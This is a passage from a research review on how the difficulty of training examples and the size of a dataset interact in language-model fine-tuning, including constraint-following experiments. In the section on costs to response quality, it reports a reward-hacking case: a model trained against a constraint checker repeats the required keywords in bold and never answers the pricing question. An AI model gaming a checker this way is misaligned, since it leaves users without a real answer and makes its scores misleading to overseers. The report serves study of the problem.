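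Some examples get the highest difficulty scores because they are noisy. Mekala and colleagues read 250 examples from the hardest 1% of Alpaca and found six (2.4%) with faulty content, whereas a cleaned version of Alpaca had removed only 0.47% of the whole dataset for such faults. An error rate of 2.4% is too low to ruin a model, but Alpaca is fairly uniform. On Deita's weaker pool, selecting examples by IFD or perplexity cut the MT-Bench score by roughly half or more.

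The scores also differ in which examples they rate as hard. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compared several measures of hardness and found fairly low correlations between them, although a 70-billion-parameter model was less accurate on the questions that each measure rated harder. A poor result from selecting examples with one score is therefore weak evidence about selecting them with another.

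Most of these scores are also poor measures of a prompt's complexity. The prompts that IFD selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens, and Xia and colleagues found that selecting by total loss favors simple prompts with long responses. The failure of such scores to beat random selection is therefore weak evidence about whether models learn more from prompts with more constraints or reasoning steps. Deita's complexity score and InsTag come closer to testing that, but neither Xia and colleagues nor Ivison and colleagues included them in their experiments on very large pools.

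## Experiments that vary difficulty and dataset size together

Most rewriting and selection experiments compare easy and hard prompts at a single dataset size, but the better choice may depend on the size. Suppose a model scores 45% after training on 1,000 easy problems and 40% after training on 1,000 hard ones, but with 100,000 problems it scores 50% on the easy set and 60% on the hard set. Easy problems would then look better to a researcher with 1,000 examples and worse to one with 100,000. Comparing 1,000 hard problems with 100,000 easy ones would favor the easy set by ten points without showing whether size or difficulty made the difference. Settling the question requires training runs at every combination of difficulty and dataset size.

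Liu and colleagues ran a grid of experiments varying both difficulty and dataset size in their 2026 study of data difficulty. The results are the main evidence for their view that larger datasets should use harder examples.

### Three datasets with different answers

Liu and colleagues first split each of three datasets into thirds by the length of the reference solution. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on each third. The table gives the fine-tuned models' accuracy on Math500 (500 competition problems) for the two mathematics datasets and on MMLU for the science dataset.

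| Training set | Easy third (%) | Middle third (%) | Hard third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, 94,000 examples | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath, 200,000 examples | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience, 200,000 examples | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

No level of difficulty was best on all three datasets, and size alone does not explain the differences. The easy third worked best on the larger datasets, the reverse of the rule Liu and colleagues later proposed. But "easy" here means short relative to the rest of the same dataset, so OpenMath's easy third may contain harder problems than OpenR1-Math's.

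Another experiment took subsets of different sizes from OpenR1-Math and removed either the longest or the shortest 10% of the solutions. Removing the longest solutions improved accuracy when the subset was small and reduced it when the subset was large. Removing the shortest did little for small subsets but helped large ones. Whether a filter that discards easy problems looks useful can therefore depend on how much data remains.

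### Seven levels of difficulty and eight sizes

The main experiment used OpenMath, which has about 3.2 million problems with worked solutions. Liu and colleagues sorted the solutions into seven bands by length: under 1,000 tokens, 1,000–4,000, 4,000–6,000, 6,000–8,000, 8,000–12,000, 12,000–16,000 and 16,000–20,000. They drew 128,000 examples from each band, then took random subsets that doubled in size from 1,000 to the full 128,000. This gave 56 training sets for each of two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They scored each fine-tuned model by its gain over the base model in average accuracy on Math500, the 2024 AIME (30 problems from an American competition) and Minerva Math (a set of quantitative problems).

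For a given dataset size, the gain rose with difficulty up to an intermediate band and then fell. This peak moved toward harder problems as the dataset grew. The gain also grew with the number of examples at every difficulty, but eventually leveled off, sooner for easy problems than for hard ones. The 7-billion-parameter model benefited from a wider range of difficulties than the smaller one.

When Liu and colleagues sorted examples by the base model's loss instead of length, the best range again moved up, from 0.6–0.8 with little data to 1.2–1.4 with more. When they sorted problems by how often a 72-billion-parameter model solved them, the best range moved from success rates above 75% with little data to 50–75% with more. More data therefore favored harder problems, but the problems that the large model usually failed did not become the best choice.

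Liu and colleagues found similar trends when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on the mathematics data, and again when they trained the smaller Qwen model on science problems and tested it on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### What else changes across the grid

Larger datasets in this experiment also meant more training. Each main run was a single pass over the data in batches of 64, so 1,000 examples gave about 16 updates and 128,000 gave 2,000. The poor results of small, hard sets may therefore come partly from too little training. Kopiczko and colleagues, who trained on long reasoning traces, found that accuracy kept improving until the model could predict nearly every token of its training data. After one pass, their model predicted only about 76% of those tokens correctly and often failed to finish its responses. A model that has seen 1,000 very long solutions once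 may have learned to reason at length without learning when to stop.

The hard sets also contain far more text than easy sets with the same number of examples. The solutions in a thousand examples from the longest band total at least 16 million tokens, which is more than 16,000 examples from the shortest band contain. This extra text makes the hard sets' weakness at small sizes more striking, but it could account for some of their strength at large sizes.

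He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Learn*, matched the token budget instead. They also measured difficulty with the model they intended to train, sampling 64 responses to each grade-school problem in GSM8K. Problems with a success rate of at least 75% counted as simple, 25% to 75% as medium, and below 25% as hard. For both a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, training on medium problems and then hard ones worked better than training on any one group or on a mixture, as measured by the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

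Here, as in the grid, hard problems alone are a poor choice for a weak model. He and colleagues suggest that the problems are less to blame than the teacher's solutions, which are often too long for a small model to imitate or skip steps it needs. If so, the best difficulty would depend on how the responses are written, even with the same prompts and dataset size.

### Synthetic arithmetic

Real problems with longer solutions also differ from those with shorter solutions in subject and style. To control for this, Liu and colleagues used iGSM, a program that generates arithmetic word problems. One problem might give the number of calculators in each backpack, define the number of hole punchers in terms of it, and ask for a third quantity that depends on both. The number of arithmetic operations in the solution sets the difficulty.

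They first trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on these problems, one on problems with 2 to 6 operations and the other on problems with 2 to 8, using 2,000 examples for each number of operations. They then treated these copies as base models, fine-tuned them for three epochs on problems of a chosen difficulty, and tested them on 50 problems at every level from 2 to 20 operations.

The best difficulty was again intermediate and rose with the number of examples. It was also higher for the copy that had already been trained on problems with up to 8 operations. This is the clearest evidence that the best difficulty rises with the strength of the base model, since the comparison of the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models showed only that the stronger one had a wider useful range. Training ran for three epochs on short solutions, which also makes it less likely that undertraining explains the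 whole pattern.

Liu and colleagues compared training on problems with 6, 10 and 14 operations, using 5,000 and 10,000 examples, and scored the results separately at each test level. Training on relatively easy problems improved the model on easy test problems but made it worse on hard ones. Training on very hard problems with too few examples made it worse at every level, including the one it had trained on. With more data, training on harder problems began to improve results on hard test problems, while adding more easy problems brought little further gain.

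A further experiment used Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which emphasizes already likely tokens by multiplying each token's effect on the model by the probability the model currently assigns to it. This method did better than ordinary fine-tuning when the problems were too hard for the amount of data, but it leveled off earlier and fell behind once data were plentiful. This fits the idea that learning unlikely tokens is risky with few examples but worthwhile with many.

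### The bound on test loss

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern as a tradeoff between two gaps. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's loss on its training examples and its loss on new examples of the same kind. The extrapolation gap comes from differences between the training problems and the test problems. They combine the two in an upper bound on the expected test loss:

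$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi_{\text{train}}}[R_{\text{test}}(\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi_{\text{train}}}[\hat{R}_S(\theta)] + C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}} \| \pi_{\text{pre}}) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n - 1}} + C \cdot \mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}}).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is a setting of the model's parameters. The theory treats training as partly random, so π_pre is the distribution of parameters after pretraining and π_train is their distribution after fine-tuning.
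- S is the fine-tuning set and n is the number of examples in it.
- R̂_S(θ) is the average loss on S, and R_test(θ) is the expected loss on test problems. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the fine-tuned parameters.
- C is the largest loss that any example can have.
- KL(π_train ‖ π_pre), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far fine-tuning moves the distribution of parameters.
- D_train and D_test are the distributions that the training and test examples come from.
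- TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
- δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails because of an unlucky sample of training examples. With δ = 0.05, it holds with at least 95% probability.

The square-root term comes from a PAC-Bayesian bound, a standard result in learning theory that limits how much worse the model can do on new examples from D_train than on S. The last term accounts for drawing examples from D_test instead. Because the loss is between 0 and C, this changes the expected loss by at most C times the total variation distance between D_train and D_test.

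Increasing the dataset size n shrinks the square-root term roughly in proportion to 1/√n but does not change the last term. If harder training data raise the square-root term and lower the last one, a larger n therefore favors harder data. A stronger base model may need to change less to fit the same data, which would lower the KL term and also favor harder problems.

Liu and colleagues suggest that harder data enlarge the KL term, because a harder task may require a model to absorb more new information. They state that this is an interpretation and that the bound does not prove it. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives some support from a different mathematical model of reasoning. In that model, too, the shortfall after supervised fine-tuning shrinks as 1/√n, and performance worsens as the average problem gets harder.

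The bound is also too loose to predict scores. The loss cannot exceed C, so the bound becomes uninformative once the KL term passes about 2n. With 128,000 examples, that limit is about 256,000 nats, or less than 0.0002 nats per parameter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The theory is better read as an account consistent with the experiments than as a derivation of their results.

The best training difficulty therefore depends on the test. Harder training data reduce the extrapolation gap only if the test contains hard problems. If the test contains only easy problems, easy training data would be closer to D_test, and a larger budget would be no reason to switch to harder data.

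### A toy calculation

A simple formula shows how such a tradeoff can move the best difficulty. This is an illustration and does not come from Liu and colleagues' paper. Suppose that difficulty d is a positive number, that the generalization gap is a·d/√n, and that the extrapolation gap is b/d, where a and b are constants. The total gap is

$$g(d) = \frac{a\,d}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{b}{d}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives a/√n = b/d², so the best difficulty is

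$$d^* = \sqrt{\frac{b}{a}}\; n^{1/4}.$$

The best difficulty grows as the fourth root of the number of examples, so 16 times as much data doubles it. With a = 1 and b = 0.36, the total gaps are:

| Difficulty d | 10,000 examples | 160,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.128 |
| 6 | **0.120** | 0.075 |
| 12 | 0.150 | **0.060** |
| 24 | 0.255 | 0.075 |

Moving from difficulty 6 to 12 makes the model worse with 10,000 examples but better with 160,000. However, at difficulty 6 the extra data alone reduce the gap from 0.120 to 0.075, and moving to difficulty 12 reduces it by only another 0.015. A stronger base model would correspond to a smaller a, and cutting a to a quarter of its value would also double the best difficulty.

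The fourth root depends entirely on the assumed formula. If the extrapolation gap fell as b/d² instead, the best difficulty would grow as the sixth root of n, and doubling it would take 64 times as much data. In either case, the best difficulty grows slowly with n. Under the fourth-root rule, it would increase by a factor of about 3.4 over the 128-fold range of dataset sizes in the main experiment.

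### The same switch in simpler classifiers

The idea that easy examples work better when data are scarce and hard ones work better when data are abundant predates its use for language models. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) derived it for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Hard examples are those close to the boundary. With few examples, the easy ones roughly locate the boundary, and keeping only hard ones leads to overfitting. With many examples, the rough position is already clear and the hard ones refine it. The researchers observed the same pattern in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

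Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, also varied the accuracy of the training labels. They simulated four combinations of scarce or abundant data with accurate or inaccurate labels. Training on a small subset of hard examples worked best only when data were abundant and labels were accurate. In the other three conditions, training on all the data worked best. They also tested the theory on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with labels from a model. Easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and hard examples when it had trained on 1.2 million.

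*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, a linear classifier with N inputs is best trained on only the 2N hardest examples from a much larger pool of P examples. With 40 inputs, the best training set has 80 examples, whether the pool has 4,000 or four million. The error then falls in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P), so a pool 100 times as large cuts the error a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

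This extreme rule is unlikely to apply to language models. The theorem assumes correct labels and a perfect measure of difficulty, and even its hard examples have labels of plus or minus one. The response to a hard mathematics problem may run to thousands of tokens and include steps beyond the model's current ability. These theories support the direction of Liu and colleagues' result, but they do not show how hard the prompts should be for instruction fine-tuning.

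The model being trained also matters in image classification. Liu, Yin and Han (2026), in *Useful to Whom?*, compared easy images with images chosen to cover each class broadly. Easy images worked better in small subsets and broad coverage worked better in large ones, but the size at which this switched depended on the model. When they trained a Vision Transformer, a different kind of network, on the same subsets, broad coverage worked better at every size they measured.

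### Studies in which more examples kept helping

The grid shows that harder data can become more useful as a dataset grows, but it does not show that difficulty matters more than size. In several studies, adding examples without making them harder improved results more than any change in difficulty did.

In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) used questions from many academic fields with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They selected examples at random, examples with longer traces, or questions on which DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with a model that does not write long traces. They treated this disagreement as a sign of difficulty. The table shows the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the tests GPQA, Math500, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, the last of which covers 285 graduate subjects.

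| Selection | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 500,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.4 | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| Longer traces | 47.5 | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| Models disagree | 47.6 | 51.9 | 51.6 |

At a given size, choosing harder examples added at most 1.6 points, while going from 10,000 to 500,000 random examples added about 7. The advantage of harder examples did not grow with size, although Liu and colleagues' result might suggest that it would. At 500,000 examples, the set chosen by disagreement did worse than the random one. The two studies are not directly comparable, since selecting for long traces still yields a mixture of difficulties, and models can disagree because one of them made a mistake. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a larger data budget always calls for harder data.

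More data also helped stronger models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score rose from 52.9 with 10,000 random examples to 57.3 with 500,000. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's average rose from 68.5 with 1,000 examples to 71.4 with 100,000. The 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on all four tests after training on 1,000 random examples than after training on LIMO's 817 hard problems. LIMO covers only mathematics, so this partly reflects the wider range of subjects in the random set.

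*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025), a report on NVIDIA's model of the same name, is a cleaner test of size because its training sets kept a similar distribution of response lengths as they grew. The researchers built seven sets of mathematics and programming examples, from 36,000 to 2.2 million, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each until its accuracy stopped improving. Performance rose throughout as the sets grew, and this training method means the gains cannot come from undertraining on the smaller sets.

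They also asked whether it was better to add new prompts or more responses to the same prompts. They fitted the average accuracy z with

$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c,$$

where x is the number of distinct prompts, y is the average number of responses per prompt, and both logarithms are rescaled to have the same spread. The estimates were a = 4.831 and b = 2.635, which suggests that new prompts matter more. But a formula with three coefficients will usually fit seven data points well, and both quantities increased together in some of the larger sets. Additional responses clearly helped too. The last set had nearly twice as many responses per prompt as the one before it and a similar number of prompts, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

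Liu, Yang and colleagues found that many of the prompts they collected were simple, with responses of around 2,000 tokens or less, and randomly discarded some of these before scaling up the dataset. Because the collection they scaled up was already fairly hard, their experiment does not show that difficulty is unimportant.

Response quality can determine whether a larger dataset helps. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on mathematics solutions from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Increasing the set from 400 examples to 1,600 raised the share of test problems that the model solved at least once from 55.0% to 66.6%. With a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, the same increase raised it only from 46.5% to 49.2%, and 200 examples gave the best result. So with a good teacher, more distinct examples still help even when the model sees each one many times.

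New prompts may also need to differ enough from the old ones to help. *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 4.8 million examples. Scores rose sharply and then leveled off with existing curated collections, but reached a higher peak with newly synthesized prompts.

The effect of dataset size also depends on the ability being trained. *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on ten abilities, using from 1 to 1,000 examples of each. Programming, biology and history kept improving with more data and with larger models. Creative writing leveled off early, while ethics and role-play hardly changed. An average across abilities can hide the fact that more data helps one a lot and another not at all.

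The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) argues instead that fine-tuning for reasoning depends less on quantity and that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough. The disagreement may come partly from using different tests. Dohmatob and colleagues collected published AIME results for models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the full 2024 AIME, a model trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 56.7%, against 53.3% for one trained on all 59,000 examples they were selected from. On the hardest AIME questions, the scores were 28.4% with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. The sets came from different sources, and a model trained on 114,000 examples scored only 47.9%, so size was not the only cause. Still, a small set may be enough for problems that the base model can nearly solve but fall well short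 on the rest.

### Depth and coverage in general instructions

Most of the evidence on difficulty and size comes from mathematics and science, so it offers little guidance on choosing open-ended requests, such as those for advice or a story. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Alignment via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, studied a broader pool of about two million instructions and tried to predict a fine-tuned model's loss from two properties of its training set.

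The first property, information depth, combines how much the model can learn from an example with how many skills the example needs:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{loss before fine-tuning} - \text{loss after fine-tuning}}{\text{number of response tokens}} \times \text{number of skill tags}.$$

Each loss is a total over the response, so if a 100-token response has four tags and its loss falls from 120 to 90, its depth is (120 − 90) / 100 × 4 = 1.2. Wu, Du and colleagues then rank each example against others on similar subjects, because creative writing tends to have a higher loss than mathematics or code. To measure the second property, coverage, they place the examples on a two-dimensional map of meaning, divide the map into a 500-by-500 grid, and count the squares that contain at least one example.

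They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 36 sets of 20,000 examples with different combinations of depth and coverage, then fitted the formula

$$\log L = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{relative depth}) + \beta_2 \log(\text{coverage}),$$

where L is the loss on held-out examples. Wu, Du and colleagues write that the two properties explain over 70% of the variation in loss, although the adjusted figure in their regression table is 67%. Both properties went with lower loss, but the coefficients were very different: −0.011 for depth and −0.141 for coverage. Doubling coverage would lower the predicted loss by about 9%, while doubling relative depth would lower it by less than 1%.

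Depth is only loosely related to difficulty. A problem far beyond the model may have a high loss that barely falls during fine-tuning, which gives it a low depth. All 36 sets were the same size, so the regression also cannot compare the value of depth with that of more examples.

In a second experiment, Wu, Du and colleagues varied the dataset size, selecting between 10,000 and 500,000 examples from the same pool, and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. With random selection, scores kept improving up to 500,000 examples. As the random sets grew, their average depth hardly changed but their coverage increased, so the benefit of size seems to have come mainly from covering more kinds of request.

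Their own method divides the map into as many regions as there are examples to select and takes the deepest example in each. It beat random selection at every size. Deita, which selects partly for complexity, had a smaller advantage over random selection as the sets grew, and sometimes fell behind it. On Arena-Hard, models trained on the entire pool sometimes did worse than models trained on smaller selections. Wu, Du and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the full pool, which contains many shallow examples in regions that deeper ones already cover.

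## Whether training on many constraints helps with few

Constraints are one of the few ways to change the complexity of an open-ended prompt in exact steps. A researcher can count them, combine them and often check each one with a short program instead of a judge. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MulDimIF*, build prompts like these two:

- **One constraint:** What is the largest animal? Start every word with a capital letter.
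- **Five constraints:** What is the largest animal? Start every word with a capital letter, include the word "largest", end with a period, give any table at most three rows, and use between 10 and 20 words.

"The Largest Animal On Earth Is The Blue Whale, Which Lives In The Ocean." is a correct response to both prompts. Answering them takes the same knowledge and reasoning about animals, and they differ only in how many requirements the response has to meet.

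Each extra constraint gives a model another chance to fail. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all the constraints in a five-constraint prompt only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Ye and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Average accuracy fell from 80.8% on prompts with one type of constraint to 36.8% on prompts with four types, which have about four times as many constraints. Independent failures alone would lower accuracy to about 43% (0.808⁴), so they could account for most of the fall.

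If following five constraints is just following one constraint five times, practice with single constraints should be enough, and a five-constraint prompt only fits more practice into one example. But if a model also has to learn to keep track of several requirements at once, training on combinations could teach it something that single constraints cannot. Whether that skill would also help with single-constraint prompts is a separate question.

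### Single constraints against combinations

*From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training directly. Its prompts came from IFEval and FollowBench. FollowBench has five levels, numbered by how many constraints each prompt contains. It includes constraints on style and situation that a program cannot check, so GPT-4 judges the responses.

GPT-3.5 responded to every prompt. Prompts whose responses met all their constraints became training data, and the rest became the test set. In one training group, most prompts had a single constraint, and in the other, most had three to five. Each group had about 260 examples, according to the published counts, which He and colleagues mixed with 10,000 ordinary ShareGPT conversations to keep the models from forgetting other skills. The table shows the percentage of FollowBench prompts on which each model met every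 constraint.

| Model and training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, no further training | 39.07 | 44.71 | 37.28 | 30.93 | 19.06 | 34.21 |
| Vicuna 7B, single | 39.17 | 39.50 | 42.07 | 30.23 | 16.97 | 33.59 |
| Vicuna 7B, combined | 39.44 | 55.90 | 47.49 | 22.27 | 16.65 | 36.35 |
| LLaMA 2 13B, no further training | 33.10 | 41.71 | 42.26 | 23.89 | 22.07 | 32.61 |
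| LLaMA 2 13B, single | 38.99 | 39.78 | 36.61 | 20.74 | 14.83 | 30.19 |
| LLaMA 2 13B, combined | 37.02 | 44.66 | 42.55 | 21.62 | 22.36 | 33.64 |

Combined training had the highest average for both models. He et al. conclude that combined training generalizes best to prompts with fewer constraints, because the smaller model improved by about 10 points at levels 2 and 3 but got worse at levels 4 and 5.

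The evidence that training on many constraints helps with few is weak. At level 1, the three versions of the 7B model score within half a point of each other. The 13B model improved at level 1 after combined training, but it improved two points more after single-constraint training, a difference of one prompt out of 50. The 7B model gained more at levels 2 and 3, with seven or eight more prompts correct at each, but the 13B model gained only three points at level 2 and almost nothing at level 3. The published results also label the combined 7B model as Vicuna 1.3 and the other two as Vicuna 1.5. Unless this is a misprint, the three models did not all start from the same base model, and the comparison is not valid.

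The losses at levels 4 and 5 are also hard to interpret. The test contains only prompts that GPT-3.5 had failed, and He and colleagues think this made the upper levels especially hard relative to the training data.

On the IFEval test prompts, combined training raised the share of fully correct responses from 26.9% to 28.9% for the 7B model and from 25.8% to 26.1% for the 13B model. Single-constraint training reached 27.2% for the 7B model and 26.3% for the 13B model. The 13B result was one more fully correct response out of 357 than with combined training.

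The results are somewhat clearer on whether training on few constraints helps with many. After training on single constraints, the 13B model did worse than before at every level from 2 to 5, where constraints are combined, including a drop of seven points at level 5.

### Reinforcement learning with up to six constraints

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, ran a larger experiment with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a teacher to write example responses. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, a program counts how many constraints each response meets, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

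"Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following" trained models on prompts from the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an open model, with one to n constraints added to each prompt and a separate run for each n from 1 to 6. It tested the models on IFEval, whose prompts have up to three constraints, and on IFBench, a test it introduced with 300 user prompts and 58 new types of constraint. Each IFBench prompt has one or two constraints, such as a requirement that the response contain two statements for every question. Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

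Papernotes' *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, a summary of the paper, lists these scores for Qwen2.5-7B, without the run for n = 4:

| Maximum constraints per training prompt | IFEval score (%) | IFBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 48.9 |
| 2 | 79.9 | 53.1 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 55.8 |
| 6 | 85.8 | 54.1 |

Training with up to six constraints raised the IFEval score by almost 15 points over training with one, although no IFEval prompt has more than three. This is much stronger evidence than the FollowBench results that training on many constraints helps with few. Pyatkin and colleagues write that training on up to five or six constraints generalized better on both IFEval and IFBench. For this model, though, the IFBench score was highest with a maximum of three and then fell by about five points. With 300 test prompts, chance could explain much of that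 fall, but there is no sign that training on more than three constraints helped with new types of constraint.

Because n is the maximum number of constraints in a prompt, the run with n = 6 still included prompts with one or two. The experiment therefore shows the value of adding harder prompts to a mixture, but not that a model can do without the easy ones. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a newer reinforcement learning method, uses a similar mixture of one to six constraints, most often three to five.

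Reinforcement learning also gives longer lists of constraints an advantage that has little to do with difficulty. A model learns nothing from a prompt when all its responses get the same score. If a prompt has one constraint and the model meets it 90% of the time, all 16 responses will meet it in about 19% of cases. With five such constraints, the chance that all 16 get the same total is about 0.02%. Supervised fine-tuning has no equivalent effect, so the gains in this experiment may not carry over to it.

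### Finding correct responses to hard prompts

Supervised fine-tuning needs a correct response to every prompt, and correct responses become rarer as prompts include more constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five models to prompts with up to five constraints. The best model, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, met every constraint on 26% of the prompts. Of the prompts that the models got completely right, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five. Keeping only correct responses would therefore leave a training set of mostly easy prompts.

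He and colleagues found the same tradeoff in a further experiment with supervised fine-tuning. They wrote 1,467 prompts, over 90% of which had three to five constraints, and used GPT-3.5 to produce two sets of responses to them. It wrote one set directly and made the other by correcting LLaMA 2 13B's own responses, one failed constraint at a time. Of the direct responses, 22% met every constraint, compared with 35% of the corrected ones. Training on the direct responses raised LLaMA 2 13B's IFEval score from 29.9% to 41.2%, while training on the corrected ones raised it to 46.2%. The prompts were identical, so the five-point difference came from the responses.

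They then kept the 515 examples whose corrected responses met every constraint. These had 3.2 constraints on average, compared with 3.8 in a random 515. Training on the correct examples gave an IFEval score of 44.6%, compared with 39.0% for the random ones. In this case, training on correct responses to somewhat easier prompts worked better than training on flawed responses to harder ones.

Much of the overall rise from 29.9% may have come from training on ordinary conversations. As before, the training data included 10,000 ShareGPT conversations. Vicuna 13B, which is LLaMA 2 13B fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations, scored 42.3% on the same test without any of the new prompts.

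### More types of constraint

He and colleagues conclude that practice with some constraints hardly carries over to unseen ones. After training on the 1,467 prompts, which used IFEval's types of constraint, LLaMA 2 13B improved by 13 points on FollowBench prompts that mix several types. But its scores on prompts about style and situation fell, and its overall FollowBench score rose only from 42.0% to 42.4%.

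Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new types of training constraint, such as copying part of the prompt, and combined them with 5 to 25 of IFEval's types. Training on all of these types gave the best IFEval score. The number of IFEval types mattered less on IFBench, as one might expect, since IFBench includes neither set of constraints. They still found that a larger and more varied set of training constraints helped models generalize.

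Variety within a constraint type also mattered. In one experiment, models trained on one range of values and tested on another, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test, did worse than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

When whole categories of constraint were left out of the training data, IFEval scores fell most without length or keyword constraints and barely changed without constraints on capital letters or format. Two training sets with five constraints per prompt can therefore differ quite a bit in value, depending on which constraints they include. The coverage argument about subjects also applies to types of constraint.

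### The cost to the rest of the response

Training a model to obey constraints can make its responses worse in other ways. Pyatkin and colleagues started one run from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already had supervised fine-tuning and training on human-style preferences. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

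One of their examples shows how this happens. The prompt is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and the answer must contain at least 972 words, five uses of the word "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model repeats the required words in bold over and over and never mentions flowers or profit. A program that checks only the constraints cannot penalize this.

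Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the problem with a reward model that rates the response as a whole. If V is the reward for meeting constraints and S is the reward model's rating, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7, \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

A response that meets the constraints but answers the question badly now gets a lower reward than one that also answers it well. The AlpacaEval win rate recovered to 31.6%, and the IFEval score was still 86.1%. But the IFBench score was only 30%, so the model lost most of its improvement on unfamiliar constraints.

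This loss is not inevitable. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also used reinforcement learning, with 22,000 prompts averaging 6.2 constraints. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judged qualities such as style. A Tülu 3 checkpoint from before preference training improved from 7.9% to 22.0% on AlpacaEval, while a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 16.6% to 15.5%.

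Two differences may explain the better result. The Tülu model started from a low win rate, so it had more room to improve. The constraints also fit the tasks better, because Peng and colleagues had a model write constraints that existing responses already met. They therefore knew that a good response to the full prompt existed. This method is unlikely to produce a constraint like using the word "interview" five times in an answer about flower prices.

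The choice of test can also hide the harm done by training on constraints. Ye and colleagues report that their training did not harm general ability, which they measured with tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. But the Tülu model that lost 12 points on AlpacaEval lost only about one on GSM8K and two on MMLU, so tests like these would have missed most of the damage.

### Prompts with ten or more requirements

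Newer training sets go well beyond five constraints. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 30,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning because models struggle particularly when a prompt has more than ten constraints. Like Peng and colleagues, they drew the constraints from existing responses. A Llama 3.1 8B base model fine-tuned on this set followed complex instructions better than Meta's instruction-tuned version, and better than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. This shows that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to handle long lists of constraints, but it provides little evidence on whether training on long lists is the best way to teach a model to handle short ones.

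Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, used fewer prompts, each with more constraints. Experts at Surge AI, a data company, wrote each prompt along with 10 to 40 criteria for judging the response, with a median of 19. In one example from Surge AI, a restaurant owner needs a weekly staff schedule that satisfies 18 requirements, including language skills, days off, religious restrictions on preparing pork, and a dishwasher on every night shift. Many of the requirements have to be considered together, since moving one person to cover a shift can leave another shift short. Five unrelated features in an answer about the largest animal don't depend on each other in this way.

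Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these prompts with reinforcement learning. The reward was the fraction of criteria that GPT-5 mini judged to be met. They then tested the model on prompts from the same collection and on two outside tests, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same collection, criteria met | 57.9 | 73.4 | 15.5 |
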